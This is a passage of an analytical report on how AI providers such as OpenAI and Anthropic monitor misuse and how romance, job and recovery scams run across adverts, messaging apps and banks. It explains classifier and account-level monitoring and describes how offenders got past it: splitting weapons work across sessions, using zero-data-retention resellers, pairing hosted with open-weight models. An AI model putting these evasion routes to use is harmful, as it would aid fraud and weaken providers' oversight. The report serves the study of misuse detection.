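# How far AI providers can detect and prevent misuse when a harm is carried out across many platforms

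## What an AI provider can see of a harm that runs across many services

AI providers such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, run large AI models and give other people access to them through an app or a programming interface (API), which lets a customer's own software send requests to a model. Both companies forbid fraud, hacking, covert propaganda and weapons development, and employ investigators to find users who break the rules. The investigators usually find one part of a larger operation. A fraudster can write a message with a chatbot but needs a phone network or messaging app to deliver it, and a bank or cryptocurrency exchange to collect the money. In 2026, two years into its public reporting on misuse, OpenAI wrote in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* that such activity "is seldom limited to one platform".

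A harm chain is the series of steps, often on different services, that leads from preparation to the damage done to a victim. The October edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a typical chain in an investment scam. Scammers who were probably in Cambodia used ChatGPT to write text messages, which they sent in bulk to US phone numbers. The texts invited people into WhatsApp groups whose names resembled that of a real investment firm. Anyone who joined saw half a dozen accounts chatting about their investments, one of them posing as an expert. The scammers had made up the whole conversation and translated it from Chinese in a single block. Eventually the "expert" would suggest that the newcomer invest too. Other scams in the report also used social media adverts, websites for non-existent firms and fake trading platforms that victims paid into.

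Each company in such a chain holds different records. The table shows which records each usually holds in an investment scam, though the details vary with a service's design and local law.

| Company | What it can usually see | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| AI provider | Requests, replies and pasted or uploaded text; the account's registration, payment and connection details | Whether anyone sent the text, who received it, whether a victim paid |
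| Advertising or social platform | The advert, its target audience, who paid for it, the accounts that posted it | What happens after a target moves to a private chat |
| Messaging app | Accounts, phone numbers, group names, sending patterns, complaints from users | The messages themselves, if the app encrypts them end to end; payments made elsewhere |
| Phone company | Sending numbers, volume and timing of calls and texts | The conversation once it moves to an app |
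| Web host | The files of the fake site, the customer who rents the space, traffic to the site | Who sent the visitors there, and what they paid later |
| Bank or crypto exchange | Payer, recipient, amount and time of a transfer | The story that persuaded the customer to pay |

The AI provider is involved early, so it tends to have good evidence of preparation and poor evidence of harm. In 2025, for example, OpenAI banned a Russian-speaking developer of password-stealing software, but nobody had run the software on OpenAI's systems, and the company could not verify what the developer had done with it elsewhere. The bank sees the exact loss but has little evidence of the preparation, and the customer may still believe in the investment when the bank sees the loss.

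### How a provider monitors use

Misuse monitoring consists of the automated and human checks a provider runs on how people use its models, and the action it takes on what it finds. It begins with individual requests. During the conversation, the provider runs a classifier, a program that scores a request or reply for signs of a forbidden use. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes several classifiers running at once, each a version of Claude specialised in one kind of harm. If a score suggests spam or malware, the system can add instructions that steer Claude's answer, and in a narrow set of cases it can stop the answer. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists similar tools: classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal material. A flag at this stage usually has mild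 consequences. According to OpenAI's help pages, the user typically gets a warning or no answer, and only egregious behaviour leads to a ban.

The first stage examines only one exchange, which is too little to detect some kinds of misuse. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) gives the example of a user who tells Claude to click a button on a website. The user may be testing the site or running a click farm, which cheats advertisers by faking interest in their adverts. The click is identical in both cases, and even if a provider adds up the scores of a thousand such clicks, the total will look innocent.

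Anthropic responded by reviewing accounts as well as individual requests. It adopted the method of Sumers and colleagues to monitor a feature, launched in October 2024, that lets Claude operate a computer. A model first condenses each exchange, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that models process), into a structured note of a few hundred tokens. The note records what the user seemed to want and what resulted. A model then reads hundreds of these notes together and writes a report on the overall pattern, usually for one user, with a harm rating and references to the relevant exchanges. A human reviewer reads the report and, if it seems to show a violation, opens the exchanges it cites and a random sample of others.

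Anthropic's staff compared the short notes with the original exchanges and rated 96 per cent of the notes accurate enough, and 98 per cent complete enough, to judge harm. These high ratings do not measure how well the system finds offenders. Sumers and colleagues call the account reports highly reliable in practice but say the reports' quality is harder to measure, and they publish no figure for the harmful accounts that the system missed. In the method's favour, it flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which Anthropic had not listed among the harms to look for.

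Human reviewers judge intent and context. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which is mainly about violence, describes how trained staff read a flagged exchange along with the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, find a violation or pass the case on. A limited number of cases go to a deeper investigation, in which staff assess the level of risk against structured criteria.

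A provider's threat intelligence team investigates organised misuse in more depth, using outside sources as well as the provider's own records. Anthropic's team compares odd account activity with normal use, checks it against published code and industry reports, and follows the social media channels, messaging groups and hacker forums where offenders gather. This outside material can connect an ambiguous account with a known crime. In one OpenAI case from 2025, somebody had registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages, which trick people into giving up passwords. In another, the users had posted evidence of their activities in a Telegram channel for Russian-speaking criminals. One of the texts in the Cambodian investment scam reached an OpenAI investigator's phone. Investigations may also start with a tip from outside. For example, a lead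 from WhatsApp was behind OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026).

OpenAI then disables the account, bans the user's other accounts and tries to stop the user from opening new ones. It also hears appeals, which give people a remedy against false positives, where an innocent user or act is flagged. It notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. That test suits a threatened shooting better than a fraud that unfolds over weeks. In scam cases, it is often more useful to pass on signals, meaning information such as a web address, phone number or payment account that helps the other companies involved recognise the same actor. A ban alone doesn't recall messages or take down websites, and the banned user may switch to another model, which is known as displacement.

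### Why the content of a request may not show its purpose

Much of what offenders ask for is ordinary. OpenAI places a "meaningful share" of threat activity in a gray zone of requests that could be innocent or abusive depending on their context, such as translating texts, modifying code and creating a website. For example, a broker's assistant and a scammer may both need an Indonesian translation of a message telling a client that a deposit has arrived and that the profit will be available on Friday. If the two requests contain the same words, no improvement in the classifier can separate them, because the difference is whether the deposit and the profit exist. A provider that refused all such translations would turn away many honest customers to inconvenience a few dishonest ones, who could use another translation tool. OpenAI therefore says that it looks for patterns of behaviour rather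 than isolated exchanges.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a purchasing case, tracked as GTG-27006, involving a user in Russia who was a self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau. The user was looking for goods with both civilian and military uses, probably for Russian government and defence customers. The goods included German-made magnetometers (instruments that measure magnetic fields), several thousand spacecraft-grade solar wafers, and oxygen systems for aircrew. Claude helped find suppliers and intermediaries in mainland China and Hong Kong, drafted requests for quotes in English, Chinese and Russian, and wrote tender documents. It also worked with browser automation software to collect prices for about 40 items per tender.

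The manager's requests were like those that purchasing departments send every day. Anthropic called them "individually mundane" and said that this makes weapons-related procurement particularly hard to identify and prevent. A classifier that blocked enquiries about magnetometers would mostly block geologists and engineers. The manager's stated purpose for the magnetometers, civilian biomedical work, did not reveal a link to weapons either.

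The manager also used Claude, through the same account, to write much less ambiguous briefings for the bureau's director. These listed the European export controls that applied, stated that direct supply was blocked, and described a route to the Russian recipient through a "sanctions-neutral jurisdiction". Anyone who read a briefing alongside a request for a quote would understand what the request was for, but a supplier who received only the request saw a buyer doing foreign outreach for an unnamed research organisation.

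Anthropic banned the account and added monitoring for attempts to open new ones. It does not say what first drew its attention, and the manager had also broken a simpler rule by using Claude from Russia, where Anthropic offers no service. The case is therefore good evidence that an account can reveal a purpose that is not visible in single requests, but weaker evidence that account review will find such a purpose in time. Before the ban, the manager had already used Claude to change the recipient on an order described as shipped. For some of the orders, Anthropic could not confirm who the final customer was. The freight company, the customs office and the bank were better placed to know. In four other cases, Anthropic found that users developing software for weapons had split the work across many sessions to conceal its full nature.

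### What a provider may see before anyone else

The briefings to the director suggest that AI providers can see something no other company in the table can, which is the office work that criminal organisations do with chatbots. OpenAI found that a scam centre, very probably in Myanmar, used ChatGPT to organise schedules, draft staff announcements, assign desks and dormitory places and manage its accounts, and that some of its operators asked about the criminal penalties for online scams. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes an influence campaign whose operators had ChatGPT write and polish work reports that revealed their own security concerns. A social media platform would have seen these people's posts and a bank would have seen their transfers, but neither would have seen their internal documents.

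The provider may also see the conversation with the victim. Some scammers pasted their targets' messages into ChatGPT and asked for a reply in the voice of an invented investment expert. On an app with end-to-end encryption, the app company cannot read those messages, so the AI provider may be the only company that can. The fake WhatsApp group is an even clearer example. WhatsApp could see only a handful of accounts talking to one another. The text that the scammers translated contained the lines of every speaker, both enthusiasts and doubters, before any had reached a target, so the content alone came close to showing the scammers' intent.

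AI providers can add even more to what is known about weapons programmes. Governments, United Nations panels and outside investigators have usually pieced such programmes together from recovered hardware and public sources. Anthropic describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group test-fired a guided rocket, the test apparently failed, and within hours its members asked Claude why. Claude's safeguards had blocked many of the group's requests, but not all.

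Information from inside an operation can be unreliable because it consists of what the operators chose to write, and they may exaggerate to impress a superior or a client. OpenAI banned a user, probably connected to a Chinese government entity, who wanted help with a proposal for a system to give early warning of travel by people classed as "Uyghur-related" and high-risk. OpenAI could not establish whether anybody had built the system. Anthropic says that its published cases are the most notable and novel ones, not typical misuse, so they show what a provider can see in favorable conditions but give little indication of how often it sees that much.

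A provider can see the same scam twice, first when a scammer uses its model to draft a message and later when someone who received the message asks the model whether it is a scam. OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to check for scams up to three times as often as they use it to carry them out. In every scam operation covered by the October 2025 report, the company saw the model correctly identify the scam for people who asked.

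### What zero data retention, resellers and open-weight models take away

Account review and investigation both need records that the provider can read and connect to a user. By default, OpenAI keeps logs of API use for up to 30 days to detect abuse, and these may include requests, replies and classifier results. Approved customers can have zero data retention, which means the provider does not keep their requests and replies. Banks, hospitals and law firms want this because their requests may contain client files or medical records. The first stage of monitoring still works, because a classifier can score a request as it passes through, but account review and investigation lose most of the records they need. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) states that the existing checks under this arrangement look at each interaction individually, so they have the same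 problem as in the click farm example.

Anthropic decided that this was not enough for its strongest models. Since the release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it has by default kept requests and replies for at least 30 days on models that meet the definition in its *Covered Models*, which is a substantial step up in capability and a higher risk if misused. Customers with zero data retention can keep it on earlier models. Many regulated companies objected, and eligible customers can for now also have zero data retention on the Fable models while Anthropic introduces a compromise. Under the compromise, described in Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the records stay in cloud storage that the customer controls, automated systems search a rolling window of them for serious misuse, and the customer's own staff review any flags. OpenAI's counterpart, Private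 Safety Processing, also searches automatically across related interactions, but it sends OpenAI the category and severity of each alert, which OpenAI can use to decide on enforcement. OpenAI's staff do not see the content unless the customer shares it.

Both designs restore some of the provider's view of activity over time. They work best where the customer is the victim, such as a bank whose access a thief is using, because the bank has a strong reason to follow up the flag. They are likely to help less where the customer is the offender or doesn't want to know what its own users are doing. They also leave the provider with little to pass on to other companies. The phone numbers, web addresses and account names that would help WhatsApp or a bank are in the text of the requests, but the investigator receives only a category and a severity.

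Some users have used zero data retention to hide their activity. In May 2026 Anthropic's biology classifier blocked requests for help with a grant application for research that would alter a virus's ability to spread. The investigation led to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in regions where Anthropic does not offer Claude, and that used a service with zero data retention to hide their content. Anthropic banned the accounts it had found. The classifier had worked as designed, but the bans did not stop the operator, who was back within days, or the platform's users, who kept reaching Claude through partners with zero data retention.

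That platform was also a middleman, which creates a separate problem. A reseller sells access to a provider's model, often without permission, and this hides the real user. In another of Anthropic's biology cases, an account that looked like one customer turned out to serve more than a dozen unrelated ones, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One of them drafted a full grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. Classifiers still work on this traffic, but account review is less reliable because the report on "the user" combines the work of strangers, and the name, payment card and internet address on file lead to the reseller. A stolen API key, the secret code that lets software use a model and bills the key's owner, causes similar confusion because the thief's requests appear to come from the owner.

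Anyone with suitable hardware can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer seeing how it is used. The developer then has no logs to search, no accounts to ban and no signals to pass on, so any safeguard has to be built into the model or applied by other companies in the chain. Offenders can also combine open-weight models with models that a provider hosts. A China-based user whom Anthropic links to military research institutions used Claude to build software for choosing targets among an opponent's air defences, and connected the software to a second model running on an internal network. Anthropic could report the connection but could not see what the user asked the second model.

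## A romance scam run through adverts, Telegram and bank transfers

In February 2026 OpenAI described a scam aimed at young men in Indonesia, which it named "Date Bait". The scammers, who very probably worked from Cambodia, used a cluster of ChatGPT accounts and one API account to pose as a dating agency. They led their targets from paid adverts to a chatbot, then to Telegram and a fake dating site, and finally to a bank transfer or digital wallet payment. Telegram is the only outside service in this chain that OpenAI named. The advertising platform, web host and banks are unknown, so we can judge their part only from what such companies can usually see and do.

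OpenAI divides scams into three stages. The ping is the first contact with a stranger. The zing is the attempt to stir a strong emotion, which is attraction in a romance scam and may be greed or fear in others. The sting is the demand for money. OpenAI introduced these terms in June 2025 to describe a fake-job scam. The zing then meant only enthusiasm, but the company later widened it to cover any emotion that makes a target easier to manipulate.

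### The adverts and the receptionist

For the "ping", the first contact with targets, ChatGPT wrote promotional texts for "Klub Romantis", supposedly a high-end dating and escort service, and drew its logo. The scammers ran the texts as paid adverts on social media, with keywords such as "golf", "yachts" and "fine dining" to reach men with expensive tastes. An AI provider can learn little from a request for this kind of copy. The advertising platform was better placed to spot the scam, because it could see who paid, which audience they chose and where the link led. A reviewer who followed the link would have met a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which asked visitors to choose from a menu of types of women and relationships. The platform could have checked the advertiser's identity, refused the advert or closed the account, and so stopped the scammers from reaching new targets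 before those targets lost any money.

Platforms do not always act on the fraud they suspect. In November 2025 the Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz published findings from internal documents of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. His article now appears on the Pulitzer Prizes' page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. According to the documents, Meta banned an advertiser only when its automated systems were at least 95 per cent certain of fraud. It charged likely scammers below that threshold higher advertising rates as a deterrent. A small advertiser could be flagged for financial fraud at least eight times before Meta blocked it. A high threshold protects honest advertisers from mistaken bans, but it also lets many suspected scammers keep advertising. Meta replied that the documents gave "a selective view" and that it had cut user reports of scam adverts by 58 per cent in 18 months.

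On 3 December 2026 the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that Meta had failed to protect its users from scam adverts. The remedies in the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) include verifying advertisers, making it easier to report suspicious adverts in bulk, and exchanging signals with banks. Meta rejected the findings. It said it had removed 16 million accounts tied to criminal scams and 159 million adverts in the past year, according to Oman Observer's *Meta ordered to protect users From AI scams on Instagram, Facebook* (2026). These figures don't measure the share of scam adverts that got through. There is also no evidence that Date Bait advertised on Meta's platforms rather than another company's.

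At the receptionist stage, OpenAI could see more than the advertising platform could. The scammers' API account presumably ran the chatbot, and if so, its instructions and conversations with visitors passed through OpenAI's systems. An instruction to flirt is weak evidence of fraud on its own, since lawful companion apps use similar ones. The chatbot's referrals to Telegram were more distinctive because they included a tracking link and a promotional code, like those a sales department uses to record which advert brought in each customer. Such a link is a good signal. OpenAI could have found it in the chatbot's replies, and Telegram could have looked for the accounts behind it. OpenAI does not say whether it passed the link on.

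### Telegram and the fake dating sites

The zing took place mostly on Telegram. Some receptionists were people using ChatGPT, and others were automated through the API. They sent increasingly romantic and sexually explicit messages, then invited the target to join a dating site called "LoveCode" or "SexAction". The site showed profiles of "available girls" and a feed of AI-written announcements congratulating invented clients on completing "missions" and winning prizes. The receptionist then handed the target to a "mentor", who used ChatGPT to write and translate messages pressing him to complete missions that each cost more than the last. He might have to pay a deposit for a hotel, for example, buy a "VIP card" or back one of the women in a contest.

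Telegram was technically able to read ordinary conversations, because it encrypts chats end to end only when users choose its "secret chat" mode. Even without reading them, it could have noticed strangers arriving through the same links and speaking to the same few accounts, or acted on complaints. Closing those accounts would have interrupted many conversations at once, though scammers can recover. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) reports that when WhatsApp banned the groups used in the Cambodian investment scam, the scammers generated messages claiming that a competitor had falsely reported them.

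The company hosting the dating sites could have inspected their files and taken the sites down. That would have been worth doing, but the sites may have been cheap to replace. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked in or around scam compounds in Southeast Asia, most of them trafficking survivors. One survivor had heard from a team leader that a copy of a fraudulent website, with its source code, cost a little over $200 on a Chinese shopping site.

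### The payments and the last demand

Victims paid by bank transfer or digital wallet. The mentor's larger and larger missions led up to a final demand, which the scammers called the "kill" but presented to victims as a "compensation settlement" or "verification deposit". In one letter, which a scammer shared with ChatGPT, the scammers told a victim to pay 20.5 million rupiah to correct an invented data processing error and promised a 35 per cent bonus afterwards. That was about $1,200 at the exchange rate then (OpenAI gives $12,000, apparently by mistake). When the scammers thought a victim had paid as much as he could, they blocked him on Telegram and marked the case as closed.

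His bank or wallet company had the last chance to prevent the loss. It could have seen him making increasingly large payments to unfamiliar accounts. It could then have delayed a transfer or asked him about it, or frozen the receiving account if it held that account too. But it could not see the dating site or the mentor's messages, and a man who believes he is paying towards a date may not want to explain the payments to a bank clerk.

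Indonesian figures give some idea of what banks can do once they know which accounts to look at. The Indonesia Anti-Scam Centre takes reports from victims and works under the country's financial regulator, OJK. By 29 April 2026 it had blocked 485,758 of 932,138 reported accounts, or just over half, according to the Indonesian National Police's *IASC Blocks 485,758 Accounts, Saves Rp614.3 Billion from Financial Scams* (2026). OJK said that by June the centre had blocked more than 557,000 accounts and frozen 674 billion rupiah (roughly $40 million), of which victims had got back almost 200 billion. OJK also warned that scammers make the money harder to trace by using money mules (people who let criminals use their bank accounts), merchants and digital assets.

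The figures cover every kind of scam and mostly describe action taken after someone has complained, when much of the money may already be gone. An AI provider could help the banks act sooner if the scammers' drafts included the receiving account numbers. OpenAI does not say whether Date Bait's drafts included them.

### What the scammers' internal records revealed

The conversations with victims were mostly flirtation and encouragement, which automated checks handle badly. Gressel and colleagues ran romance scam dialogues through three widely used content filters, including OpenAI's Moderation API, and the filters flagged none of them. Providers' full monitoring of accounts goes beyond ready-made filters like these, but the result is consistent with the difficulty of detecting a scam by judging one exchange at a time.

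Date Bait's internal requests were far less ambiguous. OpenAI found that the scammers used ChatGPT to write daily reports on their targets. One report listed each victim's identity and status, the staff assigned to him, and his "kill" value, meaning the estimated amount in rupiah to demand from him at the end. The scammers also used ChatGPT to analyse their accounts, update the dating website and track the performance of departments called "Lead Generation", "Reception Team" and "Supervisor Team". Chinese-speaking supervisors relied on it to translate their messages to Indonesian-speaking workers. A few users told the model that they worked in scams, including one who gave "scammer" as an occupation when asking for tax advice.

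A classifier might mistake a mentor's message for part of a game, but a list of named people with "kill" values beside them is hard to explain innocently. The list was also the only evidence that identified people who had not yet made their largest payment. Someone who read it in time could, in principle, have alerted the police or a bank before they made it. OpenAI reports that it banned the accounts, but does not say how long the operation had been running or whether anyone contacted the people listed.

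The same records are the main source for the size of the operation. According to them, the scammers might have been dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and generating thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI warned that its evidence came mainly from the scammers' own inputs and that it could not verify the claims independently. Elsewhere in the same account, it stated more firmly that the scam was "likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month". The two estimates are compatible. If the scammers took $5,000 a day from 300 victims a month, for example, the average loss would be $500, which is believable given a final demand of $1,200. But staff with quotas have reasons to exaggerate, and a "kill" value records what the scammers hoped to get rather than what victims paid.

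Other evidence suggests that this way of working is common. Gressel and colleagues began asking their interviewees about AI in late 2024, and all 34 people they interviewed from then on said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. Workers commonly pasted in a victim's latest messages, or the whole conversation, and asked for a reply. The sample is not representative, because the researchers found many of their interviewees through charities and survivor networks. Still, the interviews suggest that Date Bait's scammers were not unusually careless in showing so much of their work to an AI company.

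### Fake lawyers and fake employers

OpenAI also reported a scam it called "False Witness", which, like Date Bait, very probably came from Cambodia. It targeted people who had already lost money to fraud. The scammers invented at least six law firms, impersonated real lawyers and the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, and offered to recover the losses. The ping was a social media post or online advert, often backed by a website, with contact details that led to Telegram or another private messaging app. For the zing, the scammers wrote as sympathetic lawyers and falsely claimed that the International Criminal Court supervised their work. They promised to charge nothing until the victim had recovered everything, but then demanded a 15 per cent "service fee", or a deposit to activate an account, before releasing any money.

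The scammers most often used ChatGPT to translate messages to and from their targets. Some also used it to produce fake lawyers' registration records and a membership card for the New York State Bar Association. An AI provider has a better chance of stopping a forged card than a translated message, because the request for a card points to deception. Advertising platforms and web hosts could also have checked details about the purported law firms that were not available in the Date Bait case. OpenAI found no evidence that the firms had state licences, and some of their street addresses did not appear to exist. Payment was harder to stop because the scammers asked for cryptocurrency, so an exchange might have been the only financial company able to intervene. The scammers also drew up fake confidentiality agreements to discourage victims from seeking outside help. The FBI and at least one of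 the impersonated law firms issued public warnings, which supports OpenAI's account of the method. OpenAI could not verify its estimate that individual victims lost thousands of dollars.

"Wrong Number", the fake job scam that gave rise to the three stages, began with a text message generated with ChatGPT and sent to what looked like a random set of UK mobile numbers, according to OpenAI's *Operation “Wrong Number”* (2025). The message offered high pay for trivial work such as liking social media posts. Anyone who answered moved to WhatsApp and then to a "mentor" on Telegram. The scammers promised an absurd rate of more than $5 for a single TikTok like, when some sellers charge less than $10 for a thousand.

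A phone company can do most at the beginning of such a scam. Ordinary text messages have no end-to-end encryption, so the company can compare their wording and links and count how many strangers a number contacts. It can then block the message or the sender, though senders can change their numbers and wording. In a lawsuit against a different scam network, Google alleged that the defendants had sent 2.5 million messages in two weeks, with links to 9,000 fake websites. The Decoder's *Google files first joint lawsuit with FBI over Chinese AI scam network* reports that AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon are working with Google and the FBI on that case. Australia has passed a law that requires phone companies, banks and online platforms to act against scams.

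One of the UK numbers happened to belong to an OpenAI investigator, which gave the company a rare view of the later steps. The introductory WhatsApp message did not appear to come from OpenAI's models. The same text would suit every target, so the scammers had no need to generate it each time. OpenAI noted in its fuller account that cold-contact texts were only a minority of what the scammers generated. Most of their requests were to translate text they could not have prepared in advance, typically a target's message into Chinese and then the reply into the target's language.

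The scammers sent some targets a small payment to build trust, then asked for a deposit of up to several hundred dollars. They told others to buy cryptocurrency and send it to a "merchant". OpenAI could not measure the total losses, but in some of the conversations supposed employees demanded refunds. These demands are better evidence of real victims than Date Bait's internal estimates, because they came from the people who had apparently paid.

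### Whether distribution or AI text decided how well the scams worked

OpenAI concluded that targeted adverts "appear to have been a key driver of engagement" in Date Bait. It also judged that how a scam reaches people plays a significant role in its success, however much AI the scammers use, but cautioned that its evidence was too fragmentary to compare scams reliably. Help Net Security's news summary of the findings, *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns*, left out that caution and concluded that impact "continues to depend on distribution networks and account infrastructure".

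The best evidence for this view comes from political influence operations, where posts from the same AI-written batch got tens of thousands of views on some accounts and almost none on others. OpenAI published no such comparison for scams. In February 2025 it described scammers who replied to social media posts by men over 40, often posts about golf. Date Bait's scammers instead paid for adverts to reach golf enthusiasts. Both groups chose their targets carefully, but there is no reported success rate for either. OpenAI also sells the text generator, so it has an interest in the finding that text mattered less.

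AI can help scammers choose and reach an audience as well as write messages. OpenAI reports that scammers who were very probably in Nigeria asked ChatGPT how to use adverts to reach wealthy people in Latin America, and had it check their proposed adverts against a platform's rules.

An advert can bring a man to the receptionist, but someone then has to keep him talking and paying. Gressel and colleagues tested how well AI does this by asking 22 volunteers to chat on WhatsApp for seven days with two partners, both of whom they believed to be human. One was an AI agent built on Anthropic and OpenAI models that are now well out of date. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI agent persuaded ten volunteers (46 per cent) and the human partners persuaded four (18 per cent). The volunteers also reported more trust in the AI partner. The AI's advantage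 cannot have come from reaching more people, because every volunteer had already agreed to talk and chatted with both partners.

The experiment was small, and nobody paid any money. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, not experienced scammers, and they recommended a different app from the one the AI agent did. We therefore can't use the results to estimate how much AI adds to the takings of a real scam. But they are some evidence that the wording of the messages still matters after an advert has found the right person.

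According to the interviews, 87 per cent of the staff in one division of about 300 people in Myanmar made first contact with victims or built up their trust, almost entirely in text. Senior staff handled the final extraction of money, which insiders considered too critical to automate. The insiders also said that trafficked labour was still cheaper than running the conversations through an API. A scam centre that lost its AI accounts could therefore carry on with human writers, though Date Bait's supervisors would have needed another way to talk to their own workers.

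From this evidence, I think distribution largely determines how many people a scam reaches, while the conversation affects how many of them pay and how much.

The advertising platform has data on the clicks, the AI provider has the conversations, and the bank has records of the losses. Nobody has yet published a study that combines these data.

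## A Cambodian scam operation found through a tip from WhatsApp

Companies sometimes share with one another part of what they know about a scam. In 2026, a tip from WhatsApp, which Meta owns, led OpenAI to a network of ChatGPT accounts. OpenAI published the case on 31 July. It judged that the accounts very likely originated in Cambodia and that their users probably worked in or around Poipet, a city on the Thai border with a long record of scam compounds.

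The scammers ran several kinds of fraud at once. Some posed as romantic partners and later steered their targets towards fake investments in cryptocurrency or gold. Others posed as gambling companies with bonuses to give away, or as police who wanted a fine for a serious crime. They used ChatGPT to write and translate messages for apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. Many of these messages promised "risk-free" returns or told the target to keep the conversation secret. The scammers also used ChatGPT to make images of forged passports, legal notices and share-purchase confirmations, and of a fake cryptocurrency trading screen.

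The scammers also used ChatGPT for their office work, so OpenAI was better placed than a messaging company to see that one business was running both the police impersonation and the romance scams.

Victims paid to unlock a reward, activate an account or settle the invented fine, and the scammers then asked for a screenshot of the transfer or for account information as proof. These screenshots often show the receiving account, but OpenAI does not say whether anyone uploaded one to ChatGPT.

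### Signs of forced labour

Some of the users' office work concerned the staff. The users made social media adverts for "chatter" jobs in Poipet that promised flights, meals, accommodation, visas and work permits. The Record's news article *OpenAI* reports that the adverts targeted people in India. Users also kept records of workers' debts, salary deductions, disciplinary fines and loan repayments, and translated discussions about overstayed visas. Some conversations mentioned apparent detention and attempts to escape.

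OpenAI could not determine any individual's circumstances from these records, but they resemble what former workers have described elsewhere. Insurance Journal's *ChatGPT Was Used ‘to Help Scammers Do Their Thing’* (2025) carried a Reuters interview with Duncan Okindo, a Kenyan who expected a customer service job in Thailand but spent four months in KK Park, a compound in Myanmar. It reports that he had to persuade at least two US estate agents a day to deposit money, and that bosses beat workers who missed their targets and shocked them with electric batons. Reuters could not verify every detail, but an anti-trafficking group confirmed that he was one of several Kenyans who had got out, and his account broadly matched those of about a dozen other forced workers. OPB's *Inside a huge compound on Thailand-Cambodia border* (2026) reports a UN human rights office estimate that around 300,000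 people work in the industry in the region.

The possibility of forced labour makes it harder for a provider to decide what to do with its findings. A ban takes a useful tool away from the operation, but the bosses may punish workers whose results get worse. A report to the police might free the workers or get them prosecuted, and some of the Poipet conversations were about that risk. The choice of police force also matters, since Gressel and colleagues found that compound managers secure protection from local authorities. OpenAI says only that it informed "relevant authorities".

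### What OpenAI passed on and what it could not establish

OpenAI banned the accounts, took steps to make it harder for the users to return, and shared signals with other companies and the authorities. It does not name the companies or say what the signals were. There is no public record of what the recipients did with the signals, so we don't know whether the tip led anyone to close a bank account or warn a victim.

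The total losses are unknown. The scammers' messages suggest that they dealt with hundreds of targets, and some mention victims who lost thousands of dollars, though OpenAI could not verify these losses. Multiplying the two figures to estimate the total would be wrong, because most people a scammer contacts may pay nothing.

OpenAI also doesn't say how many accounts were involved or when the misuse began. Loan repayments and overstayed visas suggest that the compound had been running for some time, but its staff could have started using ChatGPT late. Other compounds have used ChatGPT since around its release. One Burmese man, forced to run romance scams in 2022, told Reuters that ChatGPT's release that year let him court dozens of targets at once. The length of use matters for judging the Poipet case because a ban after two weeks would have prevented much more of the harm than a ban after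 two years.

### Earlier tips between OpenAI and Meta

OpenAI and Meta have given each other tips since at least 2024. The first well-documented tip went from OpenAI to Meta. OpenAI's *Romance-baiting scam* (2025) describes scammers who used OpenAI accounts to write and translate messages in Japanese, Chinese and English, often in the voice of a young woman who dabbled in online investment. They used the messages on Facebook, Instagram, X and the messaging app LINE, among other services. OpenAI banned the accounts and shared its findings with Meta, which then traced related activity on its own platforms to a newly established compound in Cambodia.

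Meta's *Cracking Down on Organized Crime Behind Scam Centers* (2024) confirms that Meta began its investigation with information from OpenAI. OpenAI's case study came out three months later, in February 2025, and mentions that Meta had "recently identified related activity", so a reader could wrongly conclude that Meta was first.

In another Cambodian case, from February 2025, Meta supplied the tip. The scammers in OpenAI's *Task scam* (2025) advertised remote work at rates such as $300 a day, plus bonuses, for a few hours spent writing five-star reviews of luxury brands. A "mentor" gave each recruit a training account in which the earnings rose quickly, then demanded an "activation fee" before the recruit could withdraw them. The scammers mostly used ChatGPT to translate short messages between Urdu and English. The scam apparently ran mainly on Telegram, a competitor's app, but Meta could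 still supply a useful lead.

In August 2025, Meta announced in *New WhatsApp Tools and Tips to Beat Messaging Scams* that WhatsApp, Meta and OpenAI had disrupted a Cambodian scam centre that offered payment for fake likes, recruited people into a scooter-rental pyramid scheme and promoted cryptocurrency investments. These details match "Wrong Number", the fake job scam that OpenAI had reported in June. OpenAI's account names a supposed employer called Lightning Shared Scooter Co, and both accounts describe the same path from text message to WhatsApp to Telegram. OpenAI mentions no tip from Meta, only a text message that happened to reach its own investigator. Nobody has said who approached whom, so the evidence supports calling this a joint action, but not a case in which one company alerted the other.

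According to the August announcement, WhatsApp banned more than 6.8 million accounts linked to scam centres in the first half of 2025. This total covers scam centres in general, not just the Cambodian operation, and includes some accounts that WhatsApp caught before they had been used to contact anyone. Meta's 2024 total of over two million accounts also covers scam centres more broadly, across five countries.

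The rise from two million to 6.8 million does not show that tips were working better. The totals cover different periods and probably different sets of services, and a scammer who loses one account can open several more. Neither announcement gives the number of bans that resulted from OpenAI's information.

### What a tip adds

Scammers make up a small share of a provider's users, and this makes weak evidence almost useless on its own. Some invented numbers can illustrate the problem. Suppose that one account in 10,000 belongs to a scammer. Before anyone has looked at a particular account, the odds that it is a scammer's are 1 to 9,999. Suppose also that the account contains a message about investment profits, and that such content is five times likelier to come from a scammer than from an honest user. Under Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability on new evidence, we multiply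 the odds by five:

1 × 5 to 9,999 = 5 to 9,999, or about 0.05 per cent.

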